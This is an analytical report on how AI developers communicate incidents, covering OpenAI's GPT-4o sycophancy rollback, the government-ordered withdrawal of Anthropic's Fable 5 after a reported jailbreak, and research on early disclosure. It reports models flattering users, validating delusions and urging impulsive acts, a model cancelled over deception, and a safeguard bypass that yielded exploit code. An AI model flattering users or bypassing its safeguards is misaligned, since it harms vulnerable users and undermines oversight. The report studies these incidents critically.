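OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not claim to have isolated the cause. It wrote that changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" when combined. It had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did. That caution was sensible four days into the investigation.

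The mechanism also explains why OpenAI needed a rollback after the patch. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued in The Decoder (2025) that once developers have trained sycophancy into a model's weights, they can't simply switch it off with a prompt. According to VentureBeat (2025), Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session within hours of the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

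### The two posts compared

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is about a page long. Three days later, the company described a more serious problem and a different kind of failure.

| | First post, 29 April | Second post, 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Flattered and agreed too much, which could unsettle or distress people | Also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, raising safety concerns that included mental health |
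| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A new signal from thumbs ratings, with other changes, weakened the main reward signal |
| Tests before launch | No results given | Standard tests and a trial with users looked good, no test measured sycophancy, and some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Decision to launch | Not mentioned | OpenAI went ahead because trial users liked the model, which it now considered the wrong call |
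| Intervention | Rollback | Patch on Sunday night, then rollback |
| Communication | Not mentioned | No proactive announcement, and too little detail in the release notes |

OpenAI's two explanations of the cause are compatible, and the first is roughly a one-sentence summary of the second. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the first post "relatively thin", though he thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything about the problem on its news site. OpenAI did not officially confirm the system prompt change until 2 May, and even then it did not quote the lines.

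More importantly, the first post omitted OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite internal concerns. A reader of that post would conclude that OpenAI had made a technical error in training and corrected it when users complained. In the second post, OpenAI disclosed that people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had sensed something wrong before launch, and that the company had overruled them because its measurements looked good. Better training data would not have prevented this management failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process included no test for it.

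OpenAI also changed how it described the harm. On 29 April it wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single personality could suit them all, which made flattery seem partly a matter of taste. On 2 May it acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The April description resembles Microsoft's early account of Bing, in which the company understated behaviour that users had already published examples of.

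The posts are less clear about the thumbs ratings. OpenAI described them in the first post as something it already used to shape its models, but in the second as an additional signal introduced by this update. It may have used the ratings in some other way before, but readers can't tell what was new. OpenAI also didn't say in either post whether it would stop using them as a reward. It promised only to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, without saying how it would measure that.

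Altman had announced the update, although OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively done so because it expected the change to be subtle. Neowin (2025) had also reported the update as an improvement in "vibes" and intuition, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had an entry dated 25 April. The entry mentioned better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which would guide conversations "toward productive outcomes". OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT's personality was better, but not how its behaviour would change.

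The franker account led to some harsher coverage. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI had not done its homework and had ignored its expert testers. The first post had not disclosed the facts behind this criticism. But Willison (2025) called the planned precautions sensible and was pleased that users would finally get proper release notes.

### What journalists and plaintiffs added

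In November 2025, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes events that OpenAI had left out of both posts, and one that is hard to reconcile with the second post.

The most serious omission was that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so. Staff called the failed update HH and the late-March version that replaced it GG. Altman had written on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI went back no further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In both posts, it assured users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. This was presumably true compared with HH, but users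 deciding whether to trust ChatGPT again needed to know about the remaining sycophancy. OpenAI could have explained its choice in a sentence, and some users would have agreed with it.

The reporters also contradict OpenAI's account of the warnings. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both statements could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Even so, a reader of the postmortem would think nobody had identified the problem before launch, although the tone team had, according to the employees.

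Four employees also told the Times that users in the trial were more likely to come back to HH every day. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in such trials, but it explained this launch by saying that users liked the model. Releasing a flattering chatbot because people enjoy it is a different mistake from releasing it because they keep returning to it. Some of the Times's sources are anonymous, but several of them agree on each point, and some employees spoke with the company's approval.

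Altman also had early signs in March, when he and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. He asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's timeline starts on 24 April, so readers would not have learned about the emails from the company. The emails concerned earlier versions and did not show that the next update would be worse. But they were a reason to test that update for sycophancy before releasing it, and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

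Plaintiffs have since cited OpenAI's statements against it. Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits filed that November allege the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Those claims concern the original model as well as the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a Californian man who survived a suicide attempt, twice quotes the first post's statement that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and presents it as an admission.

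OpenAI had limited that statement to "this update". The lawyers leave out those words and apply the rest to conversations from March 2025, weeks before the update existed. The quotation therefore can't establish what was wrong with the versions Lines used, and the claim has to rest on the chat logs and other evidence. The case is still a warning to companies that hope a short, vague apology will be legally safer than a full account, because the lawyers quoted the shorter post, and its lack of detail made the quotation easier to misapply.

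State officials are now asking OpenAI for more information than it volunteered. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed records about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and then reinforced their delusions. OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry. These cases cover far more than four days in April, and the allegations remain unproved.

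### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI promised to tell users about even subtle updates and to include known limitations, but it has done so unevenly. In its release notes, it described a small change to GPT-4o's instructions on 12 May 2025, and on 7 June it warned that a new voice update could reduce audio quality and produce stray sounds resembling adverts or music. Between those dates, OpenAI announced in one sentence that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. This was a good brief notice because it gave both the action and the reason. But OpenAI had put the faulty version into use less than a week earlier without an entry in the notes, so their readers learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it, five weeks after the promise.

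A worse lapse followed in 2026. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two of its settings and accidentally reduced a third, "Extended". People who chose Extended for more careful answers got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February. Its entry for that date describes both the intended and accidental reductions. Several later entries describe changes of tone in a few favourable sentences and list no limitations. OpenAI still publishes regular notes, and they are more informative than the entry of 25 April 2025, but it has not kept the promise as worded.

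OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements looked good. The best evidence that it meant this came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's deception. But Astra was a major model with a much more alarming fault than sycophancy, so its cancellation doesn't show that testers' unease would now stop a routine update.

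Outsiders can judge OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy only by its results. Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former US government technologists, noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default model in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Researchers at Stanford and MIT also found it better in conversations about mental health, though the Stanford team's lab director said it could still miss harmful patterns in long exchanges.

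OpenAI kept its promise to let users choose between personalities, and by late 2025 they could pick ones such as "candid" or "friendly". It also revised the Model Spec in September 2025 using suggestions from the public, which partly fulfils its promise to explore "democratic feedback". It is doubtful that more choice reduces sycophancy, since a person who wants flattery can now ask for a warmer chatbot.

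The evidence on whether OpenAI has put users' long-term satisfaction first is discouraging. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal without rewarding flattery in training, but OpenAI had released HH partly on the basis of daily return rates.

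OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" stage, in which volunteers would try some updates before release. It mentioned no such stage in its model release notes up to August 2026, though it might have run one without listing it. It has gone beyond its promises on openness in general. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

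### What OpenAI gained and what its silence cost

Publishing the explanation in two stages worked well. Teams had met on Monday to find the cause, and by Tuesday night OpenAI could name one that has held up. Publishing it then meant that users did not have to rely only on posts on X until Friday, when OpenAI's second post disclosed that it had overruled its testers. That disclosure was embarrassing, which made it more believable, and it helped the public judge whether OpenAI had acted responsibly. It helped less than it appeared to in May, because later reporting showed that OpenAI had been selective in what it said about the warnings and the replacement model.

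OpenAI's initial silence harmed users more than it harmed the company's reputation. People who noticed the new tone could not look up whether the model had changed, and people who didn't suspect a change were even less protected. One user reported that, after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. Someone in that position might think the chatbot's enthusiasm revealed something true about them, and a plain notice that an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable would have given them another explanation.

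Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a message inside ChatGPT, and neither advises people to reconsider medical, financial or personal decisions they had made with the withdrawn model's encouragement. Georgetown Law asked in its brief how OpenAI had told users that they had received the kind of responses it described on 2 May. Nobody can say how many people such a notice would have helped. The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalised and three who died, but the cases were spread over months and several versions of the model.

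## What can a developer say when a government orders the withdrawal?

OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o and could look for the cause in its own training process. In June 2026, Anthropic had to announce a withdrawal that the US government had ordered, for reasons that officials had not fully explained and that Anthropic disputed. Customers lost two models within hours and got them back within three weeks. The company and the government gave conflicting accounts of what happened on the first day.

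### From launch to return

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations that use it to defend their systems. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with unusually strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

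The company was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

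*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the first days from interviews with people on various sides. Anthropic's posts give most of the later dates.

- **Tuesday 9 June 2026.** Anthropic releases both models.
- **Thursday 11 June.** Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards.
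- **Friday 12 June, about 1pm Eastern Time.** The government phones Anthropic and, according to a source at the company, gives it 90 minutes to take both models down.
- **5:21pm.** A letter from the Commerce Department arrives, barring all foreign nationals from both models. By about 10pm nobody can use them.
- **Friday 26 June.** The department lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions.
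- **Tuesday 30 June.** The department lifts the controls on both models.
- **Wednesday 1 July.** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

The 90 minutes ran from the phone call. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* describes the deadline as a chance to act before licensing restrictions followed. Anthropic let the deadline pass, and the letter came almost three hours later. It took effect at once and carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic then needed about four and a half hours to shut the models down.

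Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

### What the government and Amazon said

The government did not publish its letter, and the public learned the contents from reporters. On 15 June, Freifeld described a copy for Reuters, reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg printed the letter a day later. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export.

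Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. Applying them to a chatbot was new. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The military intelligence rule also concerns specific countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

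Officials gave other reasons in public. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in a weekend post that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had not needed a review by other departments.

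These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak or cut off a suspect partner, but neither step would help if the government objected to foreigners having such a capable model at all. To estimate how long Fable 5 would be unavailable, customers needed to know which reason had led to the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to pose the same threat.

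Amazon did not confirm Jassy's call. It said governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that it does not share the details. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Jassy raised it with White House officials during a call on another subject. He also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models, though the government restricted only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name them.

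### Claims that rest on one side's word

Much of the public story comes from unnamed people who have a stake in how the dispute is seen. Several of the disputed claims appear in two further Axios articles. *They screwed us* (2026) reports officials' complaints from the first weekend, and *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's version of the whole dispute.

| Claim | Who makes it | What others say |
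|---|---|---|
| The government allowed 90 minutes to withdraw the models | A source at Anthropic | An official describes hours of failed attempts to persuade the company |
| The government approved the launch | Anthropic and a person close to it | Another source close to the company said only that the government had not objected |
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | Sacks and a source familiar with the administration's thinking | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
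| Lutnick wanted the models offline altogether | One US official | The letter restricted only foreign nationals |
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person | Anthropic says the White House never raised this with it |
| The flaws were minor, and other models could find them | Anthropic | Outside experts who read Amazon's report agreed, while officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities |

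The alleged refusal matters most for judging Anthropic, and the two accounts of it may describe the same conversation. Amodei reportedly argued on the Friday that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model taken down that afternoon could reasonably have heard this as a refusal, while Anthropic could reasonably have thought it was asking what it needed to fix.

The claim that the government approved the launch is weaker than it sounds. In July, a White House official said of OpenAI's next model that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But eight days earlier, Lutnick had posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". If officials could not agree on whether they approve models, Anthropic may have sincerely taken a lack of objection for approval.

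### What Anthropic said on 12 June

Anthropic announced the withdrawal that night. The first paragraph of its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* told customers that the government had ordered the change, that both models were going offline for everybody, and that all other Claude models would keep working. The company then wrote that the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. It said its "understanding" was that the government believed it knew of a jailbreak, wording that marked the explanation as an inference.

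Most of the rest defended Fable 5. Anthropic reported that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It thought perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, so it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people using them. It wrote that the technique in question had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

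The company left out several things it knew or could easily have explained. It mentioned "verbal evidence" from the government but not the demand to withdraw the models that afternoon, so when Sacks described a refusal, he seemed to be revealing something Anthropic had hidden. It also left out Lutnick's stated reason, the risk from foreign military intelligence. It is unclear whether Anthropic was free to publish the letter, and the reason was very general, but readers would have learned more from that reason than from being told there were no specifics. The statement also did not explain why an order about foreigners had cut off Americans too.

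Anthropic also wrote that it believed the order was a misunderstanding. According to the US official's account in Axios, Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that call came before the statement, Anthropic already had reason to doubt that there was a misunderstanding. Even without the call, Anthropic was guessing what the government was thinking, and the guess encouraged customers to expect the models back soon.

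Anthropic promised more details "over the next 24 hours", but the page still had none on 24 October. Some information came out the next day through Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. This was useful, but customers who had read the promise had no reason to look for the details in a news article. By Sunday Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks, which may have made publishing more seem unwise, but Anthropic could have told readers so in a one-line update.

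### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic published its full account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), 18 days after the shutdown. It named Amazon as the source of the report and explained the problem of checking nationality. It also disclosed, as the first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had both identified a flaw and written code showing how to exploit it.

Defenders look for flaws every day, and they write working code to prove that a flaw is real. But such code is closer to an attack than a list of weaknesses is, and an official reading the report would probably have noticed it first. Anthropic added that every model it had tested could produce the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models. If so, being able to write the code did not make Fable 5 unusually dangerous, and the company's original judgement still holds.

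Anthropic should still have mentioned the code, which it very probably knew about. It wrote on 12 June that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and it had shared Amazon's report with Moussouris by the next day. The omission made Anthropic's case look stronger than the evidence available to readers justified. Disclosing the code alongside the tests on older models would have been more persuasive, though Anthropic may not have finished those tests on the first night.

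In the 30 June post, Anthropic also wrote that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that anything getting through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure resistance to other jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users see a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Telling users inside the product is an improvement on OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o.

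Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave a precise figure for the classifier's benefit but no rate for these false flags, and how much the change disrupts users' work depends on that rate. Someone who sends 200 harmless requests a day would lose one if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.5% of them, and ten if it wrongly blocked 5%.

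By Anthropic's account, the technique that the classifier blocked gave access only to routine defensive work that many weaker models could already do. If so, blocking it would make the world barely safer while inconveniencing programmers, and the main benefit was that the government let the model return. Anthropic came close to admitting this when it wrote that it had acted "even so", but it presented the classifier as a safety improvement.

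It also made the government's view of the safeguards sound simpler than it may have been. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The official quoted by Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. The two accounts are compatible, since testers can consider a safeguard strong and still want it strengthened, but Anthropic told customers only about the favourable assessment.

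Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic described a closer partnership, including earlier government access to new models and a proposed industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It did not mention that the government could reimpose the controls, which a business deciding whether to rebuild its software around Fable 5 would want to know.

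### The case for objecting in public

Because the Commerce Department published nothing about its reasons, the first detailed account that most people could read came from Anthropic, which knew the model and had to answer to its customers.

If Anthropic had written only that it was suspending the models to comply with an order, many customers would have concluded that Fable 5 was dangerous or had been hacked, and they might have thrown away good work. Customers also had a right to know that someone outside the company had made the decision, since this affects whether they blame Anthropic, complain to the government or choose a supplier in another country.

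Publicity also let other people challenge the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than 100 security and technology executives had asked the government in an open letter to lift it. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern, whether the company had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem, and what would restore access. A customer sued the government five days later. Much of this might have happened anyway once reporters had the government's letter, but a notice that gave no reason would have made it harder.

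A developer can also object to an order while complying with it and still respect the law. Anthropic obeyed within hours and wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A reader who agreed could oppose this order and still support a later one that followed such a process.

### The case against a public dispute

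A future order may concern a danger that officials can't describe without helping attackers. The developer will again have a financial reason to call the problem trivial, and its customers will remember that Anthropic said the same. Some will look for ways around the order. Others will stop believing developers' objections, including correct ones. In June, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and planned to sell shares to the public, so even an accurate defence was bound to look self-interested.

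Some officials blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak as much as the jailbreak itself. Axios reported that the company's post dismissing Amazon's findings had "added fuel to the fire". A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. These sources were defending a decision under heavy criticism. Nobody can tell whether a milder statement would have brought the models back sooner, because their return also depended on technical changes and the approval of several agencies.

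Anthropic's own warnings had made its position harder to explain. It had said for months that its Mythos models' hacking skills made them too dangerous for general release, and in June it had to persuade the government that a way past Fable 5's safeguards was unimportant. Both claims can be true if the bypass didn't give users access to the dangerous skills. But officials who had taken the warnings seriously had some reason to be alarmed.

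Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. A legal expert quoted anonymously by Bloomberg Government similarly asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if officials could react so aggressively to results the developer considered wrong. If developers were less open, officials would have less information when issuing future orders, whatever developers said about those orders in public.

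OpenAI objected more quietly two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Cybersecurity Dive quotes its complaint that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, developers and defenders. OpenAI did not argue about whether its model was dangerous, and on 8 July it confirmed a general release for the following day. Its task was much easier because it had not yet launched the model publicly, so no one lost access, and no official had accused it of ignoring a jailbreak.

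OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which was legally true. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the process in the executive order. A developer misleads its customers about who is in control if it says only that it is cooperating voluntarily when refusing might lead to an order. OpenAI was right to say that the government had asked.

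On balance Anthropic was right to object that night, but it should have limited the objection to what it could support. The letter was almost enough to support its complaint about procedure. Its technical argument depended on a report that readers couldn't see, and it left out the fact most likely to count against it. A better first notice would have described the afternoon's demand, given the government's stated ground, objected to the lack of evidence and said Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Anthropic could have published the detailed technical defence a few days later, once outside experts had checked it and the company could release its tests on other models.

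### Evidence on trust

A poll taken during the dispute suggests that Anthropic had little public trust to draw on. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults between 18 and 29 June. It found that 30% trusted the government more to judge the safety of AI models and 14% trusted Anthropic more, so more than half chose neither. Among Republicans the figures were 38% and 9%. Of all respondents, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 15% wanted AI companies to have it.

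The poll doesn't show whether Anthropic's statement reduced trust in the company, because the published results include no comparison from before the dispute. The results also don't show support for this particular order. Although 81% thought the government should be able to block a system found to pose a risk, Anthropic had said much the same, and the dispute in June was about whether anyone had found such a risk. The most widely shared view, held by 89%, was that companies should disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Neither side had published Amazon's report or the government's assessment when it announced its position.

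There is less evidence from customers. Bloomberg Government reported frustration among security and technology companies, some of which had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and much of the criticism it reported was about the restriction itself. The customer that went to court, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government, not Anthropic. One lawsuit can't show what hundreds of millions of users thought, but at least this customer knew from the announcement that the government had made the decision.

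Politicians abroad drew a conclusion that no wording from Anthropic could have prevented. Nolan quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who said that AI had become as essential as electricity and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. A foreign hospital or company could fully accept Anthropic's explanation and still decide to keep a second supplier outside the United States.

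## How soon should the first notice go out?

Anthropic's statement on the night of the Fable 5 order included a doubtful guess about the government's thinking, while OpenAI gave users no official notice for about two days after patching GPT-4o. Staying silent leaves people relying on answers the developer already distrusts and lets others explain what happened, but a developer that explains the cause early may have to retract what it said.

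Public relations staff often worry more about having to retract an early statement than about somebody else breaking the news, although most of the experimental research concerns the second risk. Practitioners interviewed for *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice* (Claeys and Opgenhaffen, 2016) said they held back partly because little is known at first, so early statements might need changing.

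### Experiments on "stealing thunder"

An organisation "steals thunder" when it discloses its own failure before journalists or anyone else can. The idea comes from trial lawyers, who advise clients to admit damaging facts before the other side raises them. In a 1993 psychology study, mock jurors found defendants who volunteered such facts more credible and less guilty. *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012) describes how Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen extended this work to organisations in 2005. People rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis, and this in turn made the crisis seem less severe.

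Claeys and Cauberghe then tested whether disclosing a crisis first could replace an apology. They recruited 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians by email and had each read one of four versions of a story about fraud at a fictional computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company either stated only the facts or also apologized. Participants rated the company's credibility on a seven-point scale.

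| Average credibility, out of 7 | Company revealed the fraud | Prosecutor revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 3.29 | 2.58 |
| Facts and an apology | 3.41 | 3.41 |

Among companies that gave only the facts, those that spoke first scored 0.71 points higher (about three-quarters of a standard deviation). When the company apologised, speaking first made no difference. Each group had only about 34 people, and the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). All four averages were below the middle of the scale, so even the companies that spoke first were still distrusted.

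A larger set of experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) pooled six of their own experiments, including some that had not found the effect individually, with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had taken a prohibited donation or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient. Those who heard it from the man himself trusted him more than those who heard it from a third party, but the source accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their ratings (r = .13).

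Some students also read a sentence or two about why the man had confessed, and others read about how he had discovered the problem. Either addition raised trust by about as much again, although it revealed nothing more about the failure. Giving both worked no better than giving one. Neither made him seem more expert, so the additions apparently increased students' trust in his honesty rather than his competence.

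A developer usually knows within the first hour whether its own monitoring, a customer or a journalist found the fault, even if it has no idea what caused it. OpenAI's brief notice about o4-mini, for instance, credited the company's own monitoring. Saying how the fault was found will help less when the explanation is unflattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that someone who confesses because an employee threatened to expose him, or who found the fault by luck, may gain nothing by admitting it.

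### Where the effect weakens

A vague admission does little good. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar, 2021) reports four studies that varied how much detail a confession contained. Highly specific confessions protected both the person's reputation for honesty and people's overall opinion of him. General and moderately specific confessions protected his reputation for honesty weakly at best, and did not protect people's overall opinion of him.

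The details in such confessions mostly concern what went wrong and how badly. A developer can often describe those before it can explain them, so these results don't necessarily favor waiting. Microsoft's first statement about Tay called some responses inappropriate without saying what was wrong with them. In these studies, general admissions of that kind did not improve people's opinions.

Faulty products are probably the closest parallel to a faulty model, and studies conflict on whether it helps a company to disclose first when its product causes harm. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018), with 180 Dutch participants, found no advantage in disclosing first when a product had caused harm, but a clear advantage when the company had behaved immorally. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad, van Laar and Hegner, 2018),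 with 273 Dutch participants, found that disclosing first did work better in a product-harm crisis. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so a difference between laboratories is an unlikely explanation. The results may differ because of the stories the studies used, or one of them may be a fluke.

A company's reputation also seems to matter. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found that disclosing first considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation but made no difference for companies with a good one. Beldad and colleagues found that well-regarded companies ended up with more trust after disclosing than badly regarded ones did. The two findings are compatible, because the well-regarded companies may have started with more trust rather than gained it by disclosing first. If Fennis and Stroebe are right, AI developers that the public already distrusts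 have the most to gain from disclosing first.

Developers who disclose a rollback early may face suspicious readers. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that disclosing first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder*, a study from South Korea, some of the 286 people who gave written answers would not take a company's early disclosure at face value. Zhou and Shin (2017), in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that early disclosure may not be equally effective everywhere. ChatGPT and Gemini have users in most of these countries, and those users all read roughly the same notice.

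Evidence from share prices is less favourable to early disclosure. *Stock market reaction to product-harm crisis response strategies* found that, over the three trading days from the disclosure, shares fell by 1.74% relative to expected returns when the firm disclosed the crisis itself and by 1.09% when the media, consumers or regulators did. Only 28 of the disclosures came from the firms themselves, against 141 from others. Firms may also come forward mainly when a fault is too serious to hide, in which case their shares would have fallen further whoever disclosed it. Even so, the study gives boards little reason to expect early disclosure to please investors.

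The Institute for Public Relations describes the benefit of being first as one of the more consistent findings in crisis communication. The experiments support this for trust and credibility, but they vary who speaks first, not how many hours pass before anyone speaks. They can't show that a notice after one hour works better than a notice after six if nobody else has spoken in between. In the Tay, Bing, Gemini and GPT-4o cases, users had published examples before the company said anything, so the company could no longer be first.

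The research applies more directly when a developer finds a fault that outsiders haven't noticed and is tempted to fix it silently. Some evidence suggests that owning up still helps developers who have lost the chance to disclose first. *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing* (Clementson, Zhao and Beatty, 2024) tested politicians' responses to scandal on 905 American voters. Confessing before exposure and apologising after it both did better than silence, stonewalling or changing the subject.

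### Rules from public health and software

Health officials often have to announce an outbreak before they know its source. The World Health Organization's *Outbreak communication guidelines* advise them to do so as early as possible, because information about an outbreak is almost impossible to hide and rumours will otherwise fill the gap. A fault in a popular chatbot is at least as hard to hide, because any user can post a screenshot. WHO also considers the first announcement of an outbreak possibly the most important, since its timing, candour and completeness shape how much people will trust later ones.

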